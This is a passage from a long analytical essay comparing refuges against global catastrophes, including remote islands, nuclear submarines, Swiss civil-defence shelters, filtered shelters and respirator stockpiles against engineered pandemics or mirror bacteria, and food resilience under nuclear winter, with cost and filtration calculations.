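In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green describe an ideal island that is thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, has no airport, and supports between 100 and 1,000 people. It also has fertile land, a harbour and a mountain at least a kilometre high, where people could escape a tsunami.

One of Turchin and Green's favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is 3,000 km from Réunion and has no airport. About 45 people live at a scientific station there, and the islands have some 3,000 sheep. The winds that circle Antarctica might delay the arrival of radioactive dust. But Kerguelen has no large trees, so survivors who could not build ships might never leave. Its 45 residents are also fewer than the roughly 70 founders Hanson used as a guide. Turchin and Green therefore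 suggest storing seeds, books and data on the best islands, which would be much cheaper than building new refuges there.

In 1918, quarantine kept New Caledonia and American Samoa free of influenza deaths. But quarantine cannot stop migratory birds from carrying a disease, and thousands of ships would be at sea when a pandemic began, some with infected people aboard. An asteroid that hit the ocean could flood low islands, and severe cooling could cover polar islands in ice. Turchin and Green conclude that islands are suitable refuges from long but relatively weak catastrophes. Their only comment on hostile AI is that hunting down small remote groups might not be worth its effort, and that this could change over time.

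Some isolated communities already live without outside supplies, so a collapse of world trade would barely affect them. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who probably number fewer than 100, attack anyone who approaches, and they seem to have survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed. Beckstead's count of more than 100 isolated peoples comes from Survival International, an advocacy organisation. Most of these peoples have met outsiders at least once. Their isolation may keep a new disease away, but they have little resistance even to common infections, so one that did arrive could be disastrous. They also have no food stores if a severe winter killed the plants and animals they eat.

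### Submarines as refuges

Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, propose using nuclear submarines as refuges from short, violent catastrophes, against which islands offer poor protection. A submarine's reactor supplies power for years, and the crew can make oxygen and fresh water from the sea. Seawater also carries away the heat that would build up in a sealed underground refuge. A submarine can hide and move, and starving or hostile survivors would struggle to board it. Turchin and Green count 130 to 150 nuclear submarines in the world's navies and guess that about half are at sea at any time.

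Their main example is the American Ohio class of missile submarines, which Jebari also used as a guide to cost. They spend an average of 77 days at sea and then 35 days in port, according to the US Navy's *Ballistic Missile Submarines (SSBNs)*. The longest patrol by an American missile submarine lasted 140 days, according to the US Department of War. A British submarine patrolled for 205 days, according to Forces News' *Record-breakers*.

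On a nuclear submarine, food usually runs out long before reactor fuel does. Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) cites media reports that the British boats were designed to store enough food for three to four months. Kefford, writing in the Spectator, describes a recent patrol on which sailors went hungry because stores had run dangerously low. These crews had a base to return to, which a crew sheltering from a catastrophe might not.

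The cheapest upgrade Turchin and Green propose, at $1 million to $100 million in total, would keep the submarines on military duty but balance the numbers of men and women in their crews and add seeds, textbooks and survival equipment. This could turn 20 to 60 submarines into weak refuges, each with supplies for a few months at most. For $100 million to $1 billion, a navy could remove the weapons from one retired submarine and fill the space with supplies. Turchin and Green would give it an international crew and paint it yellow to show that it was peaceful. They estimate that a new submarine designed as a refuge would cost about $2 billion, and a fleet of ten $100 billion.

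The estimate for the second option assumes that the submarine would carry supplies weighing as much as its missiles. An Ohio-class boat was built to carry 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each, or 1,416 tonnes. Turchin and Green allow 5 kg of food and other supplies per person per day, so a crew of 155 would use 775 kg a day, and 1,416 tonnes would last 1,827 days, or five years. They think a submarine could go about five years at most without a major overhaul in port. This doesn't account for volume. Solid rocket fuel is denser than most packaged food, so the missile tubes alone would probably hold less than five years' supplies at that rate. But Turchin and Green think 2 to 3 kg per person per day might be enough.

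Finding a suitable submarine may be harder than they assumed. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) describes a 42-year service life for each Ohio-class boat, with two periods of about 19 years separated by a four-year refuelling and overhaul. A boat that retired on schedule would be near the end of its second load of fuel, and might need another long and expensive refuelling before becoming a refuge. The first boat is due to retire in 2027 and the last in 2040, but the US Navy plans to keep up to five in service longer in case their replacements are late. A later edition of the report puts the delay to the first replacement at 17 months. The second replacement will cost about $9.3 billion. A refuge would not need missiles or the quietest possible engines, but $2 billion for a new one still looks low.

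Turchin and Green put the chance that submarines would ensure human survival in a catastrophe at 1 to 10%, depending on the event. Submarines would not help against a superintelligent AI, or if the land stayed uninhabitable for more than 10 to 50 years. A very large ocean impact could sink them. In a nuclear war, the enemy would hunt missile submarines and would probably have destroyed their bases. In a pandemic, a crew that surfaced after four months might find the disease still spreading.

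### Civil-defence shelters in Switzerland and elsewhere

Switzerland can shelter far more people than any submarine fleet could. It has a place for every resident in about 360,000 private shelters and 2,300 large public ones, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Shelters a Swiss phenomenon* (2022). Where a municipality is short of places, anyone who builds a large residential building, generally one with 38 rooms or more, has to include a shelter. Owners who build homes without one must pay a contribution instead, according to swissfederalism.ch's *New brochure on population shelters*.

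The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Faktenblatt Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025) raises that contribution to 1,400 francs per place, based on the current cost of adding a shelter to a new building. At Jebari's lower estimate of $13 million per occupant, a purpose-built refuge would cost several thousand times as much per person. But people can leave a Swiss shelter once the attacks have stopped and radiation has fallen, while Jebari's refuge is meant to last for decades.

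Many of the Swiss shelters are old. Bangkok Post's *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* describes an inspection of one beneath a block of flats, where the blast door would not move and the escape tunnel led to a deep manhole with no ladder. Swissinfo reported a plan to abolish private shelters with fewer than seven places, because their ventilation units are more than 40 years old and nobody makes replacements.

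Russia's invasion of Ukraine led the Swiss government to renew its shelter network. The new rules require beds and dry toilets in public shelters that lack them, and allow local authorities to demand shelters in smaller buildings. Newly Swissed reports a planned investment of about 220 million francs over 15 years, and Swissinfo reports that the cantons hold about 880 million more from owners' contributions. Replacing every protective structure in the country would cost over 12 billion francs, according to an official consultation document on the website Demokratis, so maintaining them is much cheaper than replacing them.

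Finland and Sweden have the next largest systems. Swissinfo reported in 2006 that Finland had 3.4 million places, enough for about 70% of its people, and Sweden had 7.2 million, enough for 81%. Germany stopped maintaining its public shelters in 2007 and by late 2024 had places for about 480,000 people, less than 1% of the population. The head of its civil protection agency expected building a new network to take at least a generation.

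Some accounts overstate what the Swiss shelters can do. Beckstead cites a claim that the law requires a home shelter to withstand a 12-megaton explosion 700 metres away. The fireball from such an explosion would have a radius of more than a kilometre, so the claim can't be right as stated. Beckstead also says that the shelters hold 4.5 months of food and basic fuel. That is hard to reconcile with shelters that still need beds and toilets, or with the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*, which says that people may use them as cellars, playrooms and club premises. The figure may describe the whole country's reserves.

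Even 4.5 months of food would be far too little for a nuclear winter. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that smoke would stay in the upper atmosphere for several years because no rain falls there to wash it out. A three-year supply of food would be eight times the Swiss figure. In the same worst case that Boyd and Wilson used for islands, food production in neighbouring France would fall by 97.5%. Swiss families might survive the attack and the fallout, but then face years of famine.

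Shelters may also fail to protect people in a pandemic. Infection could spread in a crowded shelter to people who entered healthy, unless the shelter kept infected people out and had suitable air filters.

Government and private bunkers protect fewer people, though some private ones could do so for longer. At least nine countries have bunkers meant to keep a government working during a war. Leaders might not reach them in the few minutes after a missile warning. The American bunker at Mount Weather was originally for men only. Radius Engineering, a US company, told customers that its shelters could support between 8 and 200 adults for six months to five years, and estimated in 2010 that 10,000 people had access to one. If the five-year figure is right, some of these shelters could outlast much of a nuclear winter. In a pandemic, however, late arrivals may already be infected, a weakness Jebari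 saw in any shelter that people flee to.

### What a new refuge would add

Suppose a new refuge would work 90% of the time. In a catastrophe that nobody else could survive, it would raise humanity's chance of recovery from zero to 90%. But if islands, submarines and existing shelters already give humanity an 80% chance, the refuge matters only in the other 20% of cases. It then adds at most 18 percentage points, which is a fifth of the benefit for the same cost.

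The figure of 18 points holds only if the refuge is just as likely to work when everything else fails. It might not be, because a disease that persisted long enough to kill submarine crews when they came ashore might also infect people leaving the refuge. A new refuge would therefore add most if it provided something that existing places do not, such as several years of complete isolation from a contaminated surface, while another shelter with a few months of food would add very little.

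This discount is easy to apply twice. The earlier estimate for a $2 billion refuge used a survey about the chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction. Such a pandemic would have to kill everyone on islands, in submarines and in shelters too, so respondents should already have accounted for these refuges. The discount belongs in estimates that start from the chance of a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, because most such disasters would leave survivors.

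The same $2 billion could also go towards improving existing options. Turchin and Green's cheapest submarine upgrade would cost at most $100 million, a twentieth as much as the refuge. If the refuge would add 18 percentage points, the upgrade would need to add only 0.9 to match it per dollar. That is slightly below their range of 1 to 10%, although the range is a guess and crews already at sea account for part of it. Improving islands has a further advantage, because a larger diesel reserve or a local supply of spare parts would help New Zealand in any long interruption to trade. Its government therefore has reason to pay for them even if it gives no weight to preventing human extinction.

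## Sealed shelters and protected buildings against engineered pandemics

Islands and submarines protect people from a pandemic by keeping them far from it. Two recent proposals would instead clean the air people breathe. Ulrik Horn, who founded a company to build shelters, designed an inflatable one that could keep a few people alive even if the air outside were full of lethal bacteria. In October 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out a plan to protect enough people to keep whole countries running.

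### The threats

An engineered disease could be deadlier than any natural one, or could spread for years before anyone fell ill, as HIV did. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1–3% within our lifetimes. Most of the diseases that worry planners would pass from person to person, but people could also catch mirror bacteria from the environment.

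Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but all known life uses the same form of DNA and the same form of protein. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so those of humans, animals and possibly plants might not detect mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest them. Mirror bacteria might therefore persist in soil, water and dust, and infect people who have had no contact with anyone sick.

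Nobody has made mirror life, but it might become possible in 10 to 30 years (Glickstein 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*). The synthetic biologist John Glass says "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it is a very bad idea (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Some scientists want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research (Cara 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Snyder-Beattie thinks this consensus has cut the risk by a factor of two to four, and that the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria has fallen from 1–2% to perhaps 0.25%. A reduction of that size would leave a risk of 0.25–1%, so 0.25% is the most optimistic figure.

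It is also unclear how bad a release of mirror bacteria would be. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of catastrophe at more than 10% but not necessarily more than 80%. The bacteria could live on only a limited range of nutrients, and they could not swap genes with ordinary bacteria, so they would adapt slowly. A commenter on Horn's proposal points out that some common antibiotics have no handedness and should still work. Snyder-Beattie doubts they would be enough, since everyone would have to take them every day for life. Even if the United States used all its antibiotic production for this, including drugs for farm animals, it could cover only about 10% of its people.

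Both Horn and Snyder-Beattie think prevention should come first, and Snyder-Beattie's programme spends most of its budget on it.

### Why Horn's shelter needs 14 logs

The highest recorded counts of live bacteria in outdoor air, about 10 million per cubic metre, occurred during dust storms. Horn assumes that mirror bacteria alone could reach this level and stay there. A person needs at most about 20 cubic metres of fresh air a day, which Horn doubles to be safe. Four people would then need 160 cubic metres a day, or 58,400 a year. Horn rounds this up to 100,000 cubic metres, and that much air would carry 10¹² bacteria to the filters each year.

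Horn also assumes that a single bacterium could kill everyone inside, and wants at most a 1% chance that one gets in. The filters can therefore let through no more than one bacterium in 10¹⁴. Engineers call this a 14-log reduction, where each log is a tenfold cut.

A HEPA filter, the standard high-grade air filter, stops at least 99.97% of particles and lets through 0.03%. In logs, that is

−log₁₀(0.0003) ≈ 3.5

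When air passes through filters in series, the fractions that get through multiply, so the logs add. Four filters let through 0.0003⁴, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is just over 14 logs. Horn uses a lower efficiency of 99.95%, or 3.3 logs per filter. Four of those would give only 13.2 logs, so the shelter would need a fifth.

Some experiments support this. During the Cold War, plants that handled plutonium used HEPA filters in series to clean the air they released. In tests at Los Alamos, such a series achieved 12 logs on average and 10 at worst. At Horn's assumed concentration, 12 logs would let in about one bacterium a year and 10 logs about a hundred. Horn is fairly certain that more filtering can reach 14.

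Extra filters do nothing about air that never passes through them. If *b* is the share of incoming air that bypasses every filter, *f* is the share of particles that one filter lets through, and *n* is the number of filters, then

share of particles that get in = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*ⁿ

If one part in a million of the air bypasses the filters, *b* is 10⁻⁶ and the protection cannot exceed about 6 logs, however many filters there are. About a million bacteria would get in each year. To meet Horn's target, the occupants could let in no more than about one cubic millimetre of unfiltered air a year.

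A leak around one of the four filters is much less serious than a leak that bypasses them all, such as one through a torn wall, a door or a waste pipe. If 1% of the air slipped past one filter, the other three would still clean it, and protection would fall from 14 logs to about 12.6.

### Keeping unfiltered air out

The shelter is a plastic bubble with a fan that keeps the pressure higher inside than outside, so air flows out through any small hole. Horn calculated that the chance of a particle drifting in through a hole 0.5 mm wide and 2 mm long is practically zero. A professor of cleanroom engineering also thought particles could not get in this way, but Horn found no experiments that tested positive pressure at the level the shelter needs.

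Wind could force outside air into the bubble if it exerted more pressure than the fan maintains inside. A gust of about 46 km/h can exert 100 pascals. Horn would therefore put the shelter inside a garage, barn or warehouse.

Horn did not expect leaks or breakdowns to be a serious problem. The fan would sit at the inner end of the air duct, so a leak in the duct would draw in clean air from the shelter, and Horn thought engineers could make every component run continuously for long periods. One critic objected that a pinhole might grow into a large tear, and that a battery fault could stop the fan and let bacteria drift in. The design handles pinholes and leaky ducts well, but a large tear or a failed fan would be much more dangerous. Solar panels, batteries and a propane generator would protect against a power cut, but not against a broken fan or broken controls. The critic also thought nobody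 could call the parts reliable until manufacturers had made millions of them and people had used them in real conditions.

The shelter is also hard to test, because nobody can try it against real mirror bacteria. Horn points out that filters block harmless particles just as effectively as bacteria of the same size. Engineers could test with those particles, pierce the walls deliberately, and check every finished unit for leaks at the factory. But a direct test of a 14-log reduction would need about 10¹⁴ particles for one to get through on average, so testers would probably have to measure each filter separately and multiply the results. If a crisis came before the tests were complete, Horn would use the shelters anyway, as a gamble with decent odds.

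People also have to go in and out, which Horn calls perhaps the most vulnerable part of the design. The airlock would use vaporised hydrogen peroxide, which laboratories already use to move germ-free animals between cages. The best protective suits Horn found reduce exposure by a factor of more than 50,000, or 4.7 logs. Horn says an hour outside would require 7 logs of reduction, but the 1% standard implies about 9. At the concentration Horn assumes, someone in a suit with a factor of 50,000 would inhale a few hundred bacteria in an hour. Trips outside would therefore have to wait until the air was much cleaner.

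The waste system must expel up to 50 litres a day without letting anything flow back. Horn recommends drawing water from an aquifer that surface water takes more than a century to reach.

### Food, confinement and cost

A year's supply of stored food costs about $1,200 per person. Some vitamins may break down and fats may go rancid, so Horn suggests refrigeration and a small indoor garden. Nobody knows how long people could stand to live in the shelter. Horn notes that COVID-19 lockdowns were mild by comparison, and doubts that humanity could stay inside until the danger passed. The shelters are meant to keep people alive while others elsewhere find a way to make life outside possible again.

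The materials for one shelter cost $46,400, including $10,300 for the bubble, $3,900 for filters and ducts, $12,000 for power and $7,200 for a year's food for six people. That is $7,733 per person, and Horn's headline figure is "below $10k". This estimate leaves out labour, a well and furniture. It also assumes six occupants, although Horn based the filter calculation on four. With four occupants, and food for only four, the materials would cost $11,000 per person. Horn expected the first commercial version to sell for $39,000, without food or power, and planned to build the first unit in early 2025.

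Even at $11,000, the shelter would cost less than a thousandth as much per person as Jebari's underground refuge. But Jebari's refuge is meant to support people for decades, and Horn's price covers one year.

### Respirators for people who have to go out

Horn would not use shelters against a disease that spreads only between people, because masks and early detection would work better. Both are central to Snyder-Beattie's plan, which has four "pillars": protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines. The first three are meant to keep society running until the medical countermeasures are ready. They should also work against unfamiliar pathogens, since any pathogen has to get into the body to do harm. Snyder-Beattie suggests they might also make biological weapons less attractive to a future AI system.

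The plan estimates that the first three pillars could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. It compares several kinds of breathing protection by their protection factor, which is the factor by which they reduce the number of particles the wearer inhales.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Daily cost over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
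| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Hazmat suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

Snyder-Beattie favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. One set of filters can last six months, and the model he showed 80,000 Hours fits about 90% of faces without special training. Beards break the seal, the inside gets damp, and health workers dislike how hard it is to talk through the mask.

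That model has no valve for breathing out, so it filters air in both directions. If an infected person wears one with a factor of 100, only one in 100 of the particles they breathe out escapes. If the person next to them wears one too, only one in 100 of those gets through the second mask. Together, the masks reduce exposure by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000.

According to the plan, even a disease as infectious as measles infects at most about one person every four minutes on average in a typical workplace. With 10,000 times less exposure, each infection would take at least 40,000 minutes, or almost four weeks of continuous contact. Snyder-Beattie therefore thinks that respirators for essential workers, with everyone else at home, could hold back almost any disease that spreads only from person to person.

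The two masks' protection factors don't multiply when the pathogen comes from contaminated soil or dust, because only the wearer's mask filters it. That leaves a factor of 100. People also have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, and against mirror bacteria they would need a room with clean air for that.

### Building a stockpile

Studies suggest that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home during a severe pandemic to keep power, water, hospitals and other essential services running. Snyder-Beattie's plan would stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million and get them to essential workers within 24 hours.

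The budget depends on respirators becoming much cheaper. The interviewer had paid about $50 for one, and at that price 30 million would cost $1.5 billion. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10, partly by using a cheaper grade of silicone. The respirators would then cost $300 million, leaving less than $7 each for storage and delivery. One commenter doubted that the US emergency management agency could distribute them in a day, and another replied that the military's logistics agency would probably coordinate distribution.

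Snyder-Beattie puts the masks' shelf life at 20 years, although the usual recommendation is about five. A $10 mask costs 50 cents per year if it lasts 20 years and $2 per year if it lasts five. Both are cheap, but a government that budgeted for masks that last 20 years would have to buy the stockpile four times in 20 years, instead of once, if they lasted only five.

Stocks of elastomeric respirators are still small. Two US government departments bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024, or 9% of the planned 30 million. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025) recommends including them in the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* also recommends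 that federal agencies and organisations that receive federal disaster funding keep at least one respirator for each critical employee.

Some private money is available. In 2026 Snyder-Beattie's team was funding ProEquip, which is working to stockpile enough equipment for essential workers across the United States. The team also wants at least three countries, with a combined population of 500 million or more, to hold six months' protection for all their critical workers by the end of 2027. Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* describes support for lobbying on better equipment, and in *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* BlueDot Impact seeks someone to spend two or three years persuading one government to build a stockpile. With about a year left before the 2027 deadline, most of this work still involves trying to get governments to buy the masks.

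### Clean rooms in ordinary houses

The plan's second pillar, which Snyder-Beattie calls biohardening, is mainly for pathogens that persist in the environment. Sterile rooms and a plastic bubble kept David Vetter, a boy with a severe immune deficiency, alive for 12 years. Plastic, air filters and careful handling also keep laboratory mice without immune systems alive. Protecting hundreds of millions of people at short notice is harder. The Swiss and Finnish shelters could hold only about 0.2% of the world's population.

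One option is to fill rooms with glycol vapour, which theatres use in fog machines. The vapour damages microbes' membranes and dries them out. It appears to be very safe to breathe, although Snyder-Beattie would like more studies of long exposure. It might reduce airborne pathogens by up to 10,000-fold (4 logs) in a closed room, but fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away in a real building, where Snyder-Beattie expects a reduction of about 30-fold (1.5 logs). The United States already produces enough glycol to treat all its industrial buildings continuously.

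In the other main option, which resembles Horn's shelter, a fan blows filtered air into the house and keeps the indoor pressure up. There are not enough HEPA filters for everyone, but people might be able to make their own from the fibreglass insulation in their walls. About 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter. When Snyder-Beattie described the idea to 80,000 Hours, it worked in theory, but nobody had tested it properly.

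Leaky houses may be the biggest obstacle. *Surviving mirror life: a manual for resilience in buildings* recommends a positive pressure of 25 pascals to overcome wind. It reports that an average house in the northeastern United States, if nobody has sealed it, leaks about 4,000 cubic feet of air a minute at 50 pascals. Leakage usually rises with pressure to the power of about 0.65, so at 25 pascals the same house would leak

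4,000 × 0.5^0.65 ≈ 2,550 cubic feet a minute

That is about 4,300 cubic metres an hour, and a fan would have to supply at least that much filtered air. According to Snyder-Beattie's plan, kitchen and bathroom fans can move hundreds of cubic metres an hour through a high-grade filter, which is enough for most houses. In a leaky house, that would be only about a tenth of the air needed.

Sealing a single room is more realistic, and by 2026 Snyder-Beattie's team was looking for someone to develop instructions for turning bedrooms into clean rooms. In rough tests, colleagues using only tape and towels had cut the particles that are hardest to filter by a factor of about 30. The target for the end of 2027 is a reduction by a factor of at least 1,000 that untrained households can maintain for a week or more.

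These rooms also depend on the electricity grid. When the power fails, the fan stops and the pressure drops, so people sheltering at home need power workers to have working respirators.

### Three logs or fourteen?

A bedroom that provided 3 logs would let in a hundred billion times as much contamination as Horn's shelter. Whether 3 logs would be enough depends on how many mirror bacteria the air would contain and how many it takes to infect someone.

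A person breathing 20 cubic metres of air a day inhales 7,300 a year. Suppose one bacterium is enough to kill, as Horn assumes, and the person accepts a 1% risk of death over the year. With 1,000-fold protection, the outside air could contain no more than about one mirror bacterium per 730 cubic metres. Horn plans for 10 million per cubic metre, about seven billion times as many.

Snyder-Beattie's team thinks concentrations of mirror bacteria would be low in many places. Outdoor air contains thousands to millions of bacteria per cubic metre, but even the most common species is often a small share of the total, and mirror bacteria would have to compete with the others for resources. The team also argues that infection might take more than one bacterium, because the airways trap and clear many inhaled particles. Both points are reasonable, but the second cannot account for much of the gap.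 If infection took 1,000 bacteria, the air could be roughly 1,000 times dirtier, but Horn's assumed concentration would still be millions of times too high for the bedroom.

The choice between the designs therefore depends mostly on the concentration of mirror bacteria in the air, which nobody can measure. Horn's figure looks very pessimistic, since it assumes that mirror bacteria would match the level of the worst dust storms on record all year. But the more hopeful estimate is based on ordinary bacteria, which have some natural enemies that mirror bacteria would lack. It would make sense to develop the bedroom design for most people and keep some better shelters in case the air is worse than expected.

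### Early detection

Stockpiled masks are useless if nobody knows a disease is spreading. The plan's third pillar relies on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for particular diseases. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Snyder-Beattie's programme funds, sequences sewage from more than 20 sites in the United States and has tried the same with nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston.

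The goal is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, a disease grows from 0.1% of the population to half in about 27 days, so the system has to detect it when around 0.1% of people have been infected. In the interview, Snyder-Beattie expected the system to be able to detect a disease at 1% by the end of the year, which would give only about 17 days' warning. A system that meets the goal would cost less than $100 million a year, by the plan's estimate. Coverage outside rich countries may be harder to arrange. A scientist in Nigeria who commented on the plan had a sequencing machine but could not easily afford the supplies to run it.

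### A few hundred survivors or a working society

Horn thinks a few hundred shelters might be enough to prevent extinction. With six people in each, 300 shelters would hold 1,800 people and cost about $14 million in materials. But Horn expects this to work mainly if mirror bacteria are abundant for the first few months and then become much rarer. Otherwise, the occupants would run out of food while the air outside was still deadly. Doubling the number of shelters would not come close to doubling the chance of rebuilding. The next large gain would come only when there were enough shelters to house the skilled workers that a modern society needs.

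Snyder-Beattie's plan aims for this second threshold from the start. If 30 million workers can keep power stations, water plants and hospitals open, laboratories can develop treatments and factories can make them. This would avoid the main weakness of Hanson's and Jebari's refuges, whose survivors would have to restart industry from almost nothing.

The formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of the value. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a biological catastrophe that would otherwise destroy humanity's whole future, and a $1 billion programme would prevent half of the loss, as Snyder-Beattie's team hopes. The gain is 1% of the future's value, or 10⁻¹¹ of it per dollar. The more favourable estimate for a $2 billion refuge was 3 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, about thirty times less.

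The comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because the figures come from its promoters and the $1 billion excludes the medical countermeasures that would finally end the crisis. Still, the plan would match the refuge if it prevented only 1.5% of the loss. Horn's 300 shelters also compare well because they are so cheap. With a 0.25% chance of extinction from mirror bacteria, they would gain about 2 × 10⁻¹² per dollar even if they saved humanity in only one such catastrophe in a hundred.

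People protected from infection by clean air could still starve if mirror bacteria also killed crops. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks that a bad release could make outdoor farming impossible for a year or more, and that factories producing food without crops would take a long time to build. To feed people in the meantime, the team wants at least three large industrial economies to increase their food stocks by a quarter by the end of 2027.

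## Feeding people when sunlight is blocked for years

The world usually holds six months' to a year's supply of food, so raising stocks by a quarter, as Snyder-Beattie's team proposes, would add three months' worth at most. A sunlight-blocking catastrophe could ruin harvests for many years. Denkenberger and colleagues reject storing five to ten years of food for everyone because it would be very expensive and take too long. Building up the stores quickly would also leave millions more people malnourished.

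The alternative is resilient food. Most of the research on it comes from people connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that Denkenberger belongs to, so there are few independent checks.

Nuclear war is the most likely cause of sunlight being blocked for years. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues cite estimates of about 1% per year for nuclear war, 0.01% for a supervolcanic eruption and 0.0001% for a large asteroid or comet impact. A nuclear war might not block much sunlight, but even if only one in ten did, nuclear war would still be ten times as likely a cause as a supervolcanic eruption.

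### From burning cities to failed harvests

In 2021 the US Congress asked for a review of what nuclear war would do to the environment, apart from radioactive fallout. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces these effects from the first explosion to their impact on society and finds large uncertainties throughout.

The outcome depends first on how many weapons explode and where. The most severe case in recent studies assumes 4,400 explosions over cities, each equal to 100,000 tonnes of TNT. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, although it says the true number could be much higher or lower. It also thinks a country at war would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it, and that some targets would lie outside cities.

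Heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away. The shock wave that follows may blow some out, but it also starts new ones. Where there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, with a column of hot air that carries smoke high into the atmosphere. Otherwise, wind may drive the fire across the city as a front. Nobody knows how well modern cities would burn, how rubble would burn compared with standing buildings, or how much firefighters could do. Past city fires are a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed.

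How high the smoke rises matters because rain soon clears it from the lower atmosphere but not from the stratosphere. Soot is dark, so sunlight warms it and makes it rise further. The amount of smoke that reaches the stratosphere depends on the heat of the fire, the moisture in the air and the mixture of black soot and other carbon in the smoke. The committee calls the removal of smoke by rain a "major unknown".

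The amount of soot in the stratosphere is roughly a product of four factors:

soot = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

The most severe case puts 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. If each of the four factors behind that figure were half as large, the total would fall to a sixteenth, or about 9 million tonnes, so fairly modest disagreements about each factor can lead to very different forecasts. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), estimates of how well cities burn range from ones that would make nuclear winter impossible to ones that would guarantee it.

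Scientists understand rather better how smoke would cool the climate. In the climate model that Rivers and colleagues use, 150 million tonnes of soot lowers the average temperature over farmland by 16°C by the end of the second year. Sunlight falls by 85% and precipitation by 68%. Land cools within weeks and the oceans more slowly, and the effects last 10 to 15 years. Beyond a certain amount of smoke, each extra tonne blocks less light than the one before.

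Cold shortens the growing season, and dim light slows plant growth. The earlier figure of over 5 billion deaths comes from a group around the climate scientist Alan Robock, which published its crop projections in 2022. That figure assumes 150 million tonnes of soot, which cuts production of the main crops by about 90% in the worst years. It also assumes that food trade stops and people adapt little. In the smallest war the group modelled, 100 weapons produce 5 million tonnes of soot, and crop calories fall by 7%. With 47 million tonnes, they fall by up to half.

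These projections use crop models well outside the conditions they were built for, and Jehn points out that nobody has calibrated the models for the light levels of a nuclear winter. Smoke and nitrogen oxides would also destroy ozone, and the extra ultraviolet light could damage crops, though this probably matters only after the largest wars.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

Researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expect much milder effects and have criticised Robock's group for pessimistic assumptions. Jehn replies that outsiders can't reproduce the Los Alamos calculations because the data and code are not easily available. But Jehn acknowledges that a small number of researchers produced most of the work predicting severe effects, much of it from the same climate simulations. Studies of crops, fish and trade may therefore agree with one another while all depending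 on a single estimate of the cooling.

The National Academies committee ran no models and did not say how likely any outcome was. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the organisation wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes". Scientists were still divided four months later, as Ross (2025) describes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*.

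Rivers and colleagues call the case with 150 million tonnes of soot a worst-case plausible shock. It is best treated as a stress test, because a food plan that could cope with it could also cope with anything milder.

### Stretching the food that already exists

Rationing could begin at once, because it needs no new production. Rivers and colleagues estimate that in May, when their model's war begins, the world holds 1.5 billion tonnes of stored food at 4 million kilocalories (kcal) per tonne. They assume a population of 7.72 billion, each needing 2,100 kcal a day:

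(1.5 billion × 4 million) / (7.72 billion × 2,100) ≈ 370 days

That estimate assumes no waste, and others are as low as six months. Without rationing, people would eat the stores in the first year, before the worst of the cold. Rationing, which mostly takes administrative work, would let governments hold back grain and dried, salted or canned meat for the coldest years.

People would also waste less food as prices rose. Rivers and colleagues use an estimate that each doubling of food prices cuts waste in shops and homes by 64%. If prices tripled, this waste would fall by about 80%. Some food would still spoil in storage and transport, but total losses after harvest would drop from 24–29% of production to 6–10%. However, prices that high would also stop poor households from buying food.

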